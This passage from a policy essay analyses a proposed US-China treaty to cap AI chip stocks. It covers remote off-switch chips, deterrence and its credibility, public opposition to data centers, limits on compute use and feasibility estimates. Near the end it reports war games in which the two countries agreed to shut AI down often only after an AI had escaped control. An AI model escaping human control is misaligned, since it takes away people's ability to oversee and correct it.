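A government that declared its data centers would also give its rival a list of targets, though part of that list is already public. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 of the largest sites, including some under construction, represent about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty would reveal little new about where those sites are, but much more about the smaller ones.

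Plan A would deliberately create this exposure by placing new data centers within the rival's reach and using chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that valuable and exposed data centers could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. The country that depended less on AI, which at present shares would be China, could also threaten to shut down both sides' chips over an unrelated dispute.

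Kokotajlo replies that the costs should be high, so that governments would destroy chips only to stop something worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that some of this deterrence would exist even without a treaty, because rivals would sabotage any state that tried to use AI to dominate them.

The threat may not be believable, however. Forethought points out that the fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence could here stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centers in return. China would have a further reason to hold back, because each country would still have its stored older chips, and destroying the new ones would widen the American advantage in computing power from about 2:1 to 10:1. A dangerous AI project is also much harder to recognize than a missile launch, and experts might disagree about it for weeks.

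A stock cap could work without remote off switches or data centers on foreign soil. Forethought leans toward starting with a ban on building more chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it much harder to remove valuable ones. Smaller stocks would also leave less for either side to destroy.

### Voters and investors

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Legislators in at least six states, including New York and Georgia, introduced bills in early 2026 to pause data-center construction, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium.

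Much of this opposition concerns power bills, water and land, so it may not turn into support for a treaty. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may not mind one in another state. A construction moratorium also differs from a stock cap, because owners could put newer chips in existing buildings and companies could build abroad. Opponents have not stopped the boom so far. The map shows 96 large sites operating or under construction and only eight contested, blocked or canceled projects, though its makers collected those eight by hand and may have missed others.

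Investors can respond faster than voters. Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% on the day in March when news of the draft licensing rule broke, and the administration withdrew the rule eight days later. White House officials also disagreed about the draft, so the share price fall was probably only one reason for the withdrawal. A freeze would threaten far more money, and pension savers would notice falling share prices before anyone could measure any reduction in risk.

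Limits on how chips are used might win domestic support more easily. Kokotajlo proposes that American companies spend 80% of their computing budgets on customers and 20% on research. His rough guess is that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. Chinese progress might slow too, since Chinese developers copy many American ideas. Users would get cheaper AI at first, and the United States would not have to wait for a treaty.

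### What would have to change

Both governments would have to believe that the race endangers them even if they are winning it. Daley warns that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept even monitoring. A serious accident could change such a leader's mind, but perhaps too late. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, though often only after an AI had escaped control.

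Washington would also have to accept Chinese growth under the ceiling, and Beijing would have to find its missing chips. Equal ceilings near the present American stock seem the most promising compromise, especially if the treaty guaranteed China some supply. The parties would need a way to settle disputes before either threatened to withdraw, but Plan A mostly leaves this to bargaining. The inspection equipment might be cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A's equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

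Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. A freeze would probably be harder to agree on, because Plan A lets the stock keep growing, with computing power limited to one doubling a year in the 2030s. A similar limit starting from 53 million H100-equivalents would allow 106 million at the end of 2027, compared with a forecast of 110 million to 135 million without a cap. This limit would do little to restrict AI development in its first year, but inspectors could start counting chips before any owner had to switch one off.
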